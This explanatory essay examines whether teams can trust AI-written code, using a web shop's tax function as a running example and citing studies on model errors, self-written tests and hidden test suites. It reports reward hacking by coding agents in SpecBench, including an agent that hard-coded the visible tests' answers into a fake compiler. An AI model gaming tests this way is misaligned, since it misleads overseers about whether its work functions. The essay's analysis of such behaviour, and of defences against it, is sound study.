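If the web shop discovers that `addTax` doesn't round, it can fix its own copy, but other shops whose agents made the same mistake won't hear about it. tomassetti.me describes a conventional code generator as "a machine we can improve", because a correction applies to everything it generates afterward. It describes a language model as "a collaborator we must supervise". Each new program a model writes starts without the shared testing that GCC gets from its users.

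Because millions of people share a model, its common mistakes can come to light, and its makers can train the next version to avoid them. *Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira and Vieira, 2026) analysed 86,726 pieces of AI-written code that failed to compile or went wrong while running. Even the largest of the seven models often made simple mistakes, and the models' code often lacked basic checks on input or memory use. Makers can work on reducing such mistakes, and anyone can scan code for them.

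But the types of error varied widely between models and between programming languages, so a lesson from one may not apply to another. The collection contains only faulty code, so it can't be used to measure how often models fail. It also excludes code that runs smoothly but gives the wrong answer, such as a total of 11.988 dollars. The shop needs its own tests to catch such errors, and an agent will probably write those too.

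Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured what happens when the same model writes the code and then the tests. They gave five models programming tasks from three standard collections and kept solutions that ran but gave wrong answers. They dropped the easiest to catch and used the hardest remaining one for each task. The models then wrote tests in one of two ways:

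1. In the same session, after producing the faulty code.
2. In a new session, from the task description alone.

The first way caught about 14 percent of the faults and the second about 25 percent. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one.

For the web shop, a model that has just written `addTax` might work out what its code returns for 9.99 and write a test that expects 11.988. The test would pass, then fail if someone later fixed the mistake. A model given only the requirement for whole cents, without the code, would be more likely to expect 11.99.

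Konstantinou and colleagues found that asking the models to reason step by step, or to check their tests, didn't remove the effect. The number of tests didn't explain it, and neither did coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. Coverage was above 95 percent for nearly every model and method, so a team that judged its tests by coverage wouldn't have noticed the problem. Even deliberately vague task descriptions led to better tests than the original description with the faulty code attached.

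Most of the models were small or cheap, such as GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and stronger models may do better. The rates are also low partly because the chosen faults were difficult. Still, the remedy takes almost no extra work, since a team only has to have the tests written before the code, or in a session without access to the code. This won't help if the description leaves out the rule about whole cents.

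### Code written to pass its tests

A compiler has no aims. GCC applies the same rules to a test program as to any other, so its results on tests are fair evidence of how it will treat similar code. A coding agent often sees the tests while it works and keeps changing the program until they pass. Its training may also have rewarded passing tests, whether or not the program did what it was meant to do. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a model scores well on such a measure without achieving its purpose.

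Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, looked for this in 30 large programming tasks, from a reader for a simple data format to a complete operating system kernel. Agents got a written specification and a set of visible tests that mostly checked one feature at a time. A hidden set checked the same features in combination, as real users would need them, and added no new requirements. The researchers measured the gap

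$$\Delta = s_{\text{visible}} - s_{\text{hidden}}$$

where each s is the share of tests that the program passed.

Every model came close to a perfect score on the visible tests but did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores was smaller for stronger models, though no model eliminated it. It generally grew with program size, and on some of the largest tasks it reached 100 percentage points, meaning a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. In an extreme case, an agent asked to write a compiler produced 2,900 lines that mostly stored the visible tests' inputs with the right answers.

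That program was clearly written to pass its tests. A gap alone is weaker evidence of this, because an agent that honestly tries to build a database may get each feature working but fail to make them work together. The difference hardly matters to a team deciding whether to read the code, since the visible test results look equally good in both cases.

Human programmers also write code to satisfy a test, and teams have long kept some tests separate for that reason. Hidden tests work for agents too, as long as the agent can't read them and doesn't get failure results so often that it can work out what they check. In SpecBench, giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it.

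### Packages and employees as alternative precedents

Third-party packages may be a better comparison for AI-written software than compilers. Most programs depend on packages whose source code the programs' developers have never read. Using a popular package without reading it is often reasonable, because thousands of projects run the same version and one maintainer can fix it for all of them. The event-stream attack showed that this protection can fail for weeks.

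New AI-written code is more like a package released this morning with one user. Teams are careful even with established packages, and *I still care about the code* notes that most worry about accepting package updates automatically. The article asks programmers to imagine being on call for an application and to consider when they would be comfortable releasing a change of 1,000 or 5,000 lines.

The comparison suggests a way to have less unread code. Trail of Bits recommends that models assemble programs from parts that somebody has already verified, and in particular that they never write their own login systems. The web shop could have its agent use an established tax package instead of writing `addTax`, and benefit from other shops' experience with it. The code that connects the package to the shop would still be new, and could pass it a rate of 20 instead of 0.2.

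Managers are the other precedent for not reading code. Schluntz compared programmers who don't read AI-written code to executives who rely on experts. Managers seldom read their staff's code, but somebody on the staff normally has. The author knows why the code works as it does, a colleague has probably reviewed it, and the manager can hold both of them responsible. If only an agent has seen the code, the manager lacks the usual reasons to trust it.

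Trail of Bits compared models to newcomers whose code needs a thorough review, largely because models lacked background knowledge. Models have become much more skilled since then, but even a highly skilled newcomer can lack that knowledge.

Managers usually give people more freedom as they prove themselves on similar work. A team could do the same with a model by recording how often its changes to each part of the program cause problems. The record would become less useful whenever the team switched to a new version of the model, much as a new version of a qualified tool needs fresh evidence.

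*I still care about the code* bases the decision on risk, which depends on how bad a fault would be, how likely it is, and how likely the team is to catch it. A better model mainly makes faults less likely. The author would still want, at a minimum, to keep track of the test code. For the web shop, the tests might be the only written record that prices must be in whole cents.
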